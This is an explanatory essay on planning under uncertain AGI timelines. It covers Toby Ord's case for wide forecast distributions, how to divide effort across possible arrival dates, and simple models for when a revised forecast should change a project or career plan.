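In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay, Ord argues that the evidence is too thin to say when AI will transform the world. It is therefore sensible to spread probability over decades and to prepare for more than one part of that range. Even someone who has weighed early AGI against late AGI can make the mistake of planning for only one date.

His forecast is for transformative AI, meaning roughly AI that could take over if it were misaligned or that doubles the pace of technological progress. He chose this milestone because most work on making AI go well has to take effect before then.

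### Why does Ord favour a wide distribution?

Ord's main reason for keeping a wide range of dates is that well-informed people disagree. Anyone with a narrow forecast must be confident that the experts who disagree are wrong, but in a dispute between equals the other side is closer to the truth about half the time. These experts also come from different fields, and nobody is well placed to judge all their evidence.

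The forecasts of supposed opponents also overlap more than their reputations suggest. In early 2026 Kokotajlo thought 2028 the most likely year for AI that matches top human experts, but gave it only a 27% chance of arriving by then. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI and a well-known advocate of long timelines, had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Kokotajlo gave a chance of more than 10% to dates after 2045, although the two milestones differ slightly.

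In 2023, Kokotajlo, Erdil and the forecaster Ajeya Cotra each predicted when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions had the same lopsided shape and overlapped considerably. Kokotajlo has since moved his forecast later, and Erdil has moved his earlier. Ord thinks mixing the three forecasts is a reasonable approach for a planner.

A plan can allow for several dates if it mixes forecasts instead of averaging their dates. Suppose one expert is sure that AGI will arrive in about 2028 and another is sure of 2045. A mixture gives each date half the probability, so a planner who uses it will prepare for both. The average falls between 2036 and 2037, when neither expert expects AGI to arrive.

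The argument from disagreement is weaker if some experts forecast better than others, as Todd's comparison of recent predictions suggests they do. The commenter on Ord's essay who urged most people to focus on early AGI accepted that distributions should be wide, but said other experts' views barely changed their own. The commenter gave a 50% chance that AI research would be fully automated within five years.

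The distribution can also be wide and lean towards early dates. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues concluded that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. If a reader gives equal weight to a forecaster who puts the chance of this at 60% and one who puts it at 4%, the average is 32%. That is high enough that urgent preparation is needed, but it leaves a 68% chance that 2027 will pass without one.

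### What would be different by 2035?

If transformative AI arrives in 2028, Ord expects the same American president, the same leading companies and roughly the same technology as today. He would bet on a scenario like *AI 2027*, in which a company recklessly lets AI improve itself.

By 2035, the United States will have had two more presidential elections. Nine years before Ord's essay there were no large language models, so the main methods of AI could change again. A financial crash could have wiped out today's leading companies, and unemployment above 10% could have made voters want much stricter rules. People who warned about AI might have lost influence because the changes they predicted had still not happened.

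American export controls on AI chips could help or harm the US, depending on when AGI arrives. They hold China back if it arrives soon. But by 2035, Chinese companies will have had 13 years and a strong incentive to build their own chip industry, which Ord thinks could put China ahead. He says the White House considered this danger when it drafted the controls but was focused on shorter timelines.

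This example counts against the same commenter's view that work aimed at early AGI generally does little harm if AGI comes late. Another reader objected that AI companies use the possibility of early AGI to justify pushing the technology forward themselves. Research on monitoring AI models probably does little harm whenever AGI arrives, but a policy that provokes a rival or speeds up development may do a lot.

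Ord therefore wants planners to be more open to ideas that wouldn't work today and less attached to plans that depend on particular companies or politicians. He also warns against giving up principles to please whoever is currently in charge. In July he gave the example of a European AI project, which he said would be pointless to start if AGI were two years away but could be the most important project of all if it were ten years away.

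### How much effort should each date get?

Hedging means giving up some of the benefit in the most likely case to do less badly in others. Ord recommends giving early dates somewhat more effort than their probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for them. No one knows exactly how much more, but a simple model shows how the calculation works.

Suppose, as in Cotton-Barratt's model, that each doubling of the work aimed at a given date adds the same amount to the chance of success. The best division of effort then gives each date a share in proportion to its probability multiplied by its leverage:

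share of effort for date i = PᵢLᵢ / (P₁L₁ + P₂L₂ + P₃L₃ + …)

Ord divides Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast by presidential term. The leverage figures in this table are invented and give double weight to work on the current term.

| When AI matches top experts | Probability | Leverage | Share of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current presidential term | 28% | 2 | 44% |
| Next term | 35% | 1 | 27% |
| The term after that | 13% | 1 | 10% |
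| Later | 24% | 1 | 19% |

In the model, the current term gets the largest share of effort, although AGI is more likely to arrive in the next one. Later dates still get more than half of the effort. For the current term to get two-thirds, leverage would have to be about five times as high in that term, not twice.

Ord thinks governments, universities and civil society put far too little effort into preparing for AGI to arrive early, but he suspects that the AI safety field may put in too much. Without a full list of the field's projects, a funder can't easily compare the field's actual division of effort with a table like this one.

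### Dividing the work between people

A field can prepare for many possible dates without each person preparing for all of them. In July, Ord advised people who can achieve something now to carry on, and those with a rare chance to build an institution or reach a senior government post not to give it up just because AGI might come first. Age and position matter because a senior official can use their influence immediately, while a student can't.

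Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, reports that the AI Futures Project similarly deliberately set its second scenario later so that its scenarios would cover more of the range of dates it considers plausible. In the new scenario, AI research is fully automated in 2030 if governments don't intervene. When work on the scenario began, its lead author, Thomas Larsen, gave roughly even odds that events would move at least that fast.

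Governments can also compare several futures. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, sets out five scenarios, including some in which AI capabilities level off. An official can check whether a policy fails badly in any of them. Without probabilities, though, the official can't use the scenarios to work out how much money to spend on each.

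Specialisation works only if somebody notices which possible dates nobody is preparing for. People choose jobs individually, often after reading the same news, and each can assume that others are covering the dates they have left out. A funder who sees many projects is better placed to correct this than any single researcher.

### Choosing work that helps at any date

Some work would be useful whenever AGI arrived. One example is equipment that lets a country check what a rival's data centres are doing without seeing private data. Governments would need it whether they made an agreement in 2028 or 2038. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander says the technology would take one or two years to get ready, and that he recently recommended grants to organisations developing it.

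Career advisers have made similar suggestions. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, list verification equipment as a project for engineers. For people in policy, they suggest work on tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers and building up the government's own knowledge of AI. Their list also includes limiting how much computing power a company can use for research, for example by reserving 80% for serving customers.

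However, work suited to every date is seldom the best for any one of them. Suppose a specialised project does 10 units of good if AGI arrives in a particular period and nothing otherwise, while a general project does 4 units whenever AGI arrives. The specialised project does more expected good only if the chance of AGI arriving in that period is above 40%. Verification equipment could be useful at many dates, but only if governments agree to use it.

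### Doing urgent work first

Another approach is to do quick work now and leave slow work for later. Suppose AGI has a 7% chance of arriving each year, which puts the median arrival date a little under ten years away. A researcher has two ideas that would be equally valuable if finished before AGI, but one would take a year and the other ten.

Doing the short project first is clearly better. The short project then has a 93% chance of being ready in time, and the long one has a 45% chance. If the long project comes first, its chance rises only to 48%, while the short one's falls to 45%.

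But there will usually be another short project to do first. Each postponement looks sensible by itself, but ten in a row would halve the long project's chance of finishing in time to be useful, leaving it at only 23%.

In Ord's volcano example, a town might need to start work at the same time on an evacuation plan and on earthworks to divert the lava. The plan could save people if the volcano erupts within a year, but the earthworks take much longer. If the mayor waits until the plan is perfect before starting the earthworks, the town may still have none in ten years, and money can't always make up for the lost time.

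### Keeping options open

A planner can also choose commitments that are easy to reverse. The student who left MIT could return if the university readmitted her, but someone who spent their retirement savings would have to earn the money again. A funder can decide each year whether to pay for another year of work.

Many of the slow projects on Ord's list require commitment, which limits how flexible a plan can be. Few people will leave a secure job to help found a research field if the money may stop after a year, and nobody reaches the top of a government department by changing careers whenever forecasts move. Someone who keeps every option open may never gain the experience that would make any of them valuable.

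### Naming the signs in advance

A planner can leave some decisions open and write down what evidence would change the plan. The AI Futures Project comes closest to doing this in public. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), the group tentatively promised new forecasts every quarter and listed the reasons for each change. Publishing regular forecasts with reasons makes it harder to ignore awkward evidence, although the next update came four and a half months later, partly because the group was busy finishing its new scenario.

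The group's experience also shows that a chosen sign can stop being useful. Kokotajlo had thought an automated coder would need a time horizon of three years at 80% reliability. In April he cut this to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. By August, Lifland and colleagues had replaced time horizons with coding uplift as their main sign.

A plan should therefore use several signs and include a fallback in case one becomes impossible to measure. It should also allow for how long the response takes. Ord doubts that the uncertainty will be resolved until AGI is very close, when there will be time only for hasty measures. A sign that appears a year before AGI is early enough to start an evacuation plan but too late to start a ten-year project.

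### *AI 2040* as a plan for uncertain dates

The most detailed public plan of 2026, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, aims to delay superintelligence rather than predict when it will arrive. It describes what the group thinks governments should do, which the group calls Plan A. In its scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China delay it until 2040.

The two countries make their agreement in 2029. They declare their computing power, let each other's inspectors into data centres and pause all new training. Research restarts in 2030 under close supervision, then pauses again in 2035 when AI matches top human experts. These AIs help people work out how to align more powerful systems.

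Some parts of the plan allow for uncertainty about how long this will take. Rodriguez and Cox report that the pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved. Hamamoto explains that each country would also build its new data centres within reach of the other's military. If the agreement collapsed, the rival would move to seize them, and the owner would destroy them to prevent this. Without this arrangement, both countries would resume the race with far more computing power than before the pause, and progress would be even faster.

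But a very long pause is also risky. Alexander expects such agreements to weaken over time, as the New START nuclear treaty did before it expired in 2026. He also cites an estimate that about 1.5% of chips could stay hidden, which might let a secret project catch up after a decade or more. The plan therefore allows extra time for alignment but can't guarantee as much as might be needed.

Plan A's authors don't think it is likely to happen, either. Rodriguez and Cox put their estimates for Plan A or something like it at 5–20%. According to Hamamoto, a published comparison of the group's plans gives it a 3–15% chance, and gives a race at nearly full speed a 25–50% chance. The comparison also covers less ambitious options, such as domestic regulation without a deal with China. Including them is a useful hedge, because a government that can't get its preferred agreement still needs something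 to do.

Many critics reject the plan because they expect superintelligence much later. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls this the strongest and loudest objection, and in some ways the best. If the danger is distant, there is little reason to accept the major downsides of slowing AI down now. Alexander concedes that if AI brings only modest innovations in the 2040s, he is "wrong about everything".

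The objection applies much more strongly to carrying out the plan than to preparing it. Rodriguez and Cox report that the first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and that the equipment would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. Pausing all new training would cost far more if AGI were decades away. Governments can pay for the preparation now and decide whether to pause once they have better evidence, provided they don't wait too long.

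### What does a hedge cost if AGI comes early?

The forecasts of November 2026 make this a practical question. Suppose a field divides its effort as in the table above, and AGI arrives in the current presidential term. The field will have put 44% of its work into that case instead of 100%, a loss of about 1.2 doublings of useful work. If each doubling adds two percentage points to the chance of success, hedging will have lowered that chance by about 2.4 points.

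This is the largest loss the hedge could cause in the model, because the model assumes that work aimed at later dates is useless if AGI comes early. The loss is still serious if the outcome is human survival. Allocating effort by probability alone would have lost about 3.7 points.

Suppose another field put 94% of its effort into the current term and 2% into each of the three later periods. This field does about 1.1 doublings better than the hedged field if AGI comes early, but about 3.8 doublings worse if AGI comes in the next term. It could make up some of that gap after the early date passed, but only with work that people can do quickly.

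*AI 2040* would have a different problem, because its schedule would be too late. It places the agreement with China in 2029, perhaps two years after the group now expects a superhuman AI researcher. Verification equipment that takes two years to develop would not be ready in 2027 unless someone had already started on it. Domestic rules and declarations of computing power would be easier to bring forward. By July, Kokotajlo already thought the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, which it could do without waiting for a treaty.

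If AGI came early, individuals would feel the loss more than the field as a whole. Someone halfway through a ten-year project may have nothing to show for it, while a colleague who chose urgent work has helped. Ord warns people not to choose a plan just to avoid regretting it later. A project that fails because AGI came early can still have been the best choice given the evidence at the start.

### Can uncertainty become an excuse?

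Ord anticipates that a government minister who hears "it could be next year or in 25 years" may pick the most convenient date. He thinks the uncertainty should instead oblige the minister to prepare for every date that experts find credible. Wiblin has observed that even officials who accept that AGI may come soon often change almost nothing in what their governments do.

One commenter agrees with Ord about wide distributions but doubts that the AI safety field is hedging well against early AGI. The commenter says that research reports on problems other than alignment almost never explain how to solve them if AGI arrives soon. The field could therefore believe it had prepared for early AGI even though much of its research would come too late.

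Vague milestones make such gaps harder to notice. Another reader pointed out that Ord's examples of transformative AI could happen years apart, and that people might argue for years about whether AI had become able to take over. Ord replied that a precise milestone can be worse for planning. If the milestone were AI doing 99% of remote jobs, the forecast might depend on a few jobs reserved for humans for legal reasons, and those jobs have little to do with the deadline for alignment.

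Both points are reasonable, but a plan can use a loose milestone for its deadline and precise ones for deciding when to act. The plan also has to commit money and people. A minister who spends 44% of a budget on the current term, rather than only saying that the date is uncertain, has made a choice that others can criticise.

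## When should a shift of a few years change a plan?

A later forecast can make a slow project worth starting, but it rarely justifies abandoning work already under way. Most revisions in 2025 were small compared with the uncertainty around them, and forecasters reversed many of them within months. How much a revision matters depends on how far away AGI seemed beforehand, how long the work takes and how disruptive switching would be.

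### The case for keeping the plan

When a forecaster revises a date, most of the probability usually stays where it was. Ryan Greenblatt's August 2025 update, for example, moved ten percentage points out of the years before 2029 and left the other 90 in the same broad periods. Daniel Kokotajlo made a larger revision, moving his median from two and a half years away to five. But if the yearly chance of AGI is constant, two forecasts with those medians still share 75% of their probability. So a plan that suited the old forecast will suit much of the new one.

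The later dates also left little time to prepare. Toner (2025), in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, argued that even people known for long timelines now expected human-level AI within about 20 years. Toner recalls that in 2016 one author wrote 8,500 words defending the claim that advanced AI had more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. In that earlier debate, people with "short" timelines thought it might be 10 or 20 years away, and wanted to start work because preparations could take years or decades. Their opponents saw no sign that it would arrive within 30 years and thought preparing would be a waste of time.

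By January 2026, according to Wiblin, longtime sceptics such as Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun thought AI that could replace a human worker was about ten years away. That would once have counted as a short timeline. Toner wrote in her newsletter, *Rising Tide*, that the prospect of human-level AI in the 2030s "should be jarring". She wanted better ways to measure and understand AI systems, independent bodies to verify their safety, international agreement about the risks and more technical expertise in government. Wiblin thinks two years is nowhere near enough for such preparations, and that ten "isn't comfortable either".

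Not everyone's timelines were this short. A commenter on the reposted essay described a room full of computational physicists who laughed when someone asked whether AI might soon replace them. In 2026, the median forecast among the Forecasting Research Institute's experts was still 2050. But Toner's argument requires only a substantial chance of AGI in the 2030s, so it is a strong reason to start preparing whichever forecast is right. It doesn't show which preparations should come first, and a shift of a few years can change that order.

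Changing plans also has drawbacks. *Enough about AI timelines*, a post by the leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced models, describes people who give up projects that might do the most good around 2029. They then spend months looking for a project that would produce results sooner. The new project is usually worse, since otherwise they would probably have been doing it already, and it may achieve less than the old one even over the same period.

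The post attributes this to treating the median date as a deadline. A project can do good before it reaches its peak, and by definition there is a 50% chance that AGI will arrive after the median. This is a good objection to abandoning a campaign or training programme, which helps a little more each year, but it applies less to a book, which has no effect until people can read it.

### Do exact dates guide anyone's decisions?

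In *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Greenblatt that precise AGI dates give people little to act on, but thought big jumps in the chance of drastic change within a few years could matter much more. Tsvi, who promotes reprogenetics, disagreed because funders had told him that AGI was coming too soon for his work to matter. He guessed that they meant about a 90% chance of AGI within 20 years, and said it would matter a great deal whether the right figure was 90% or 40%.

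Lowering the chance of AGI within 20 years from 90% to 40% would matter to someone funding a 20-year project, because the project's chance of finishing before AGI would rise from 10% to 60%. Most revisions are much smaller. If the yearly chance of AGI is constant, that change moves the median from six years away to 27. The change in the Metaculus forecast over 2025 would have raised the same project's chance only from 12% to 17%. Tsvi is right that funders act on forecasts, but a revision of that size should change a funder's mind only if the project was already close to being worth the money.

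PauseAI US's leader takes a stronger position than Mowshowitz, arguing in a post that a project is probably too fragile to be worth doing if every new forecast affects it. One commenter strongly disagreed, arguing that it would be very useful to know more precisely when the most important decisions about AI will be made, and that forecasting work had already made governments and other outsiders pay attention. The leader answered that dates cause panic and lead people to quibble with the forecast instead of facing the danger.

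That answer concerns persuasion more than planning. The reply is more convincing for planning, because some valuable work can't be done quickly. A ten-year research programme isn't badly designed just because its value depends on having ten years.

### How much more must a slow project be worth?

A simple model shows when a revision should affect the choice between fast and slow work. Suppose AGI has the same chance of arriving every year, and its median date is m years away. The chance that it hasn't arrived then halves every m years. If a project takes L years and is useless unless it finishes before AGI, its chance of being useful is:

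2^(−L/m)

A ten-year project takes eight years longer than a two-year one, so it must be worth 2^(8/m) times as much to be the better choice.

| Years until the median date | Two-year project finishes first | Ten-year project finishes first | How much more the ten-year project must be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 10% | 6.3x |
| 4.5 | 73% | 21% | 3.4x |
| 6.5 (Metaculus, start of 2025) | 81% | 34% | 2.3x |
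| 7.8 (Metaculus, January 2026) | 84% | 41% | 2.0x |

A ten-year project has to do a certain number of times as much good as a two-year one to be the better choice. When AGI seems three years away, moving the forecast a year and a half later cuts that number almost in half. Someone whose ten-year project would do five times as much good should reject it before the revision and start it afterwards. With the Metaculus dates, the revision changes the choice only if the ten-year project would do between 2.0 and 2.3 times as much good, and few people can estimate the value of their work that precisely.

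A shift of the same number of years therefore matters much more when AGI seems close. The multiple of 6.3 halves if the median moves from 3 years away to 4.8, while the multiple of 2.3 halves only if the median moves from 6.5 years away to about 35.

Differences in impact between projects can easily outweigh the effect of a shift in timelines. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord says that the risk of finishing too late might cut the expected value of a five-year project by a fifth or even a half, but that a project with 10 or 100 times the impact of the alternatives would remain far ahead. In the model, those losses correspond to medians of about 15 and 5 years away, so moving the median by a decade changes the project's value by a factor of only 1.6. However, people seldom know in advance which project will have ten times the impact, and those who love a slow project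 may be too ready to believe that theirs will.

Later dates don't necessarily make it safer to put off slow work, either. Tsvi's *The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022) estimates that starting a plan to prevent catastrophe n years earlier lowers the risk by roughly f·n, where f is the yearly chance of catastrophe around the time the plan would take effect. For a ten-year plan, the chance that AGI arrives in the tenth year is 3.9% if the median is 6.5 years away and 3.8% if it is 7.8 years away, so starting a year earlier is worth almost the same under both forecasts. If the median moves from 3 years away to 4.5, the chance rises from 2.6% to 3.6%, so the later forecast makes it more urgent to start.

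These figures are upper limits because they assume that AGI would be catastrophic without the plan and that the plan would certainly work. The post's own rough estimate is that each year gained lowers the risk by a third to half a percentage point, which it still describes as a large reduction.

### Why does the remaining time matter more than the date?

Someone starting a project needs to know how much time they have from today, and a later predicted date for AGI doesn't always mean they have more. If the chance of AGI arriving is the same every year, a forecaster who learns only that it hasn't arrived yet will move their median date a year later each year. A new ten-year project will then look as promising as it did the year before.

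A plan can also go out of date when the forecast hasn't moved. Suppose someone's median forecast is the start of 2030, and it is the same at the start of 2027 as it was at the start of 2025. The wait has fallen from five years to three, and the multiple that a new ten-year project must reach has risen from 3.0 to 6.3. This affects the choice as much as a large revision would.

For people partway through a project, the decision depends on how much work remains. If the median forecast for AGI is three years away, a researcher four years into a ten-year project has a 25% chance of finishing the remaining six years of work before AGI, compared with 10% for someone just starting a similar project. It may therefore make sense to continue a project that would not be worth starting now.

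### What if the yearly chance isn't constant?

In real forecasts, the yearly chance of transformative AI varies. Ord's forecast has a median of 2038, about 12 years away when he published it. A constant yearly chance with that median would mean a 16% chance of transformative AI within three years and a 0.3% chance that it takes more than a hundred. Ord gives each of these a 10% chance. For someone who shares his view, the model understates the chance that quick projects will finish before transformative AI arrives, and greatly understates it for extremely slow ones.

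The constant-chance formula can still work well for comparisons in between. Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast left a 72% chance that AGI would not arrive before January 2029 and a 24% chance that it would not arrive before January 2037. A project that finishes in January 2037 would therefore have to be worth three times as much as one that finishes in January 2029 to be an equally good choice. The formula gives the same answer with his five-year median.

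The formula works badly for someone who takes very different forecasts seriously. Suppose a reader in late 2026 gives equal weight to two forecasts, one with a median one year away (close to the AI Futures Project's November forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher) and one with a median 12 years away (like Ord's). The median of the mixture is about 2.8 years away. With that number in the formula, a ten-year project would have to be worth 7.5 times as much as a two-year one.

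Averaging the chances under the two forecasts gives a very different result. The two-year project has a 57% chance of finishing before AGI and the ten-year project has a 28% chance, so the slow one has to be worth only twice as much. If AGI comes early, the slow project will almost certainly finish too late and the quick one probably will too, so the choice depends mostly on what happens if AGI comes late. Giving the early forecast 70% of the weight instead of 50% would raise the required multiple only to 2.6.

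The formula understates the importance of a revision to a narrow forecast. A forecaster might be certain that AGI will arrive between four and eight years from now and consider every moment in that period equally likely. A six-year project would then have a 50% chance of finishing before AGI arrives. If new evidence moved the whole period two years later, the project would be certain to finish in time. Under the formula's assumption of a constant yearly chance, the same shift in the median, from six years to eight, would raise the project's chance only from 50% to 59%.

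A confident forecaster should therefore change plans more readily than an uncertain one, though those changes will be mistakes if the confidence is misplaced. People whose forecasts cover a wide range of dates, as Ord recommends, have less reason to respond to each revision.

### Which decisions are most sensitive?

A revised forecast matters to someone choosing between a doctorate and a job, but someone about to graduate can mostly ignore it. If the median moves from 3 years away to 4.5, the chance of completing a five-year doctorate before AGI rises from 31% to 46%, while the chance of completing a final year rises only from 79% to 86%. Qualifications and contacts may also help before graduation or after AGI arrives, which would make both choices less sensitive to the forecast than these figures imply.

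Building institutions and communities, like starting a doctorate, takes years to produce results. Forethought expects outreach to school and university students to be worth much less if AGI arrives in 2027 than if it arrives in 2035 or 2045. Safety features built into AI chips are also slow, since engineers must develop them, governments must require them, and the new chips must then replace the old ones. A few extra years could decide whether they arrive in time.

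Measures that help only if AGI comes very soon become less worthwhile when forecasts move later. In August 2025, Greenblatt wrote in a Redwood Research post that full automation of AI research within three years now looked about half as likely to him. Suppose an emergency measure costs 10 units and does 50 units of good if automation comes within three years. At a 25% chance, its expected benefit is 12.5 units, so it is worth doing. At half that chance, its expected benefit is about 6 units, so it isn't. Greenblatt lowered his probability of automation by 2033 only from 50% to 45%, so a measure that helps if automation comes by then would have lost only a tenth of its expected benefit. But a measure that could prevent a catastrophe may do enough good to be worth its cost even at the lower chance.

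A shift of a few years can also change investment decisions. Forethought says that shares in today's leading AI companies are most valuable if AGI comes soon, because over a longer period rivals could overtake those companies or a slump could wipe out much of the shares' value. A donor who holds such shares to pay for future safety work should therefore diversify when AGI forecasts move later.

Short projects are much less sensitive to such shifts. The 2025 change on Metaculus would have raised a two-year project's chance of finishing before AGI by only three percentage points. PauseAI US's leader says the group's proposed pause is also robust, because it doesn't depend on exactly how advanced AI has become. That argument is persuasive if AI advances faster than expected, but less so if AGI is decades away, because the benefits people give up during a pause grow with every year it lasts.

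### How large and lasting should a revision be?

Before changing a plan, a person can work out the required multiple under the old forecast and the new one. If the slow project clearly exceeds both multiples or clearly falls short of both, the revision gives no reason to switch. If it falls between them, the decision also depends on how long the new forecast is likely to last.

Suppose changing projects takes someone six months, during which they do no useful work. They switch in response to a new forecast, then switch back when it reverts a year after the first switch began. By the time they resume the old project, a year and a half has passed and they have done only six months of work. To make up for this, the new project would have to do three times as much good per month as the old one. If the new forecast lasted three years, 1.4 times as much would be enough.

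The 2025 revisions would mostly have failed this test. By April 2026, Kokotajlo had reversed more than half of the delay in his forecast for automated coding. According to Wiblin, industry opinion had reversed within two months of October 2025. A researcher who left urgent work for a ten-year project in November 2025 would have seen the reason for leaving weaken soon after starting.

It is hard to tell in advance which revisions will last, even when they correct a mistake in a model rather than react to one disappointing product. Much of the 2025 change came from such corrections, but the AI Futures Project was relying mainly on a different method within eight months of releasing its new model. A sensible precaution is to give up a commitment only when a revision has survived a few updates and is supported by more than one kind of evidence.

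Waiting for confirmation carries little risk when forecasts move later, but it can carry much more when they move earlier. Assuming a constant yearly chance of AGI, the probability that it arrives during a six-month wait is 4% if the median arrival date is eight years away and 29% if it is one year away. People should therefore respond faster to evidence that AGI is close than to evidence that it is far away, even if they trust both equally.

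The revision of November 2026 is a difficult case because it is large enough to affect even short projects. In the model, moving the median date for a superhuman AI researcher from the end of 2028, Kokotajlo's August estimate, to the end of 2027 lowers a two-year project's chance of finishing first from about 55% to 28%. Much of the evidence comes from one company, so the dates could move later again, but waiting a year to find out could use up most of the available time.

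People who haven't yet committed to a plan can act on the new forecast straight away, because they have nothing to switch from. A funder can use it for the next round of grants while continuing to pay for existing projects, and a new graduate can look for urgent work first. Someone partway through a slow project that would be hard to restart has more reason to continue, unless they could do far more good in the next year by leaving.
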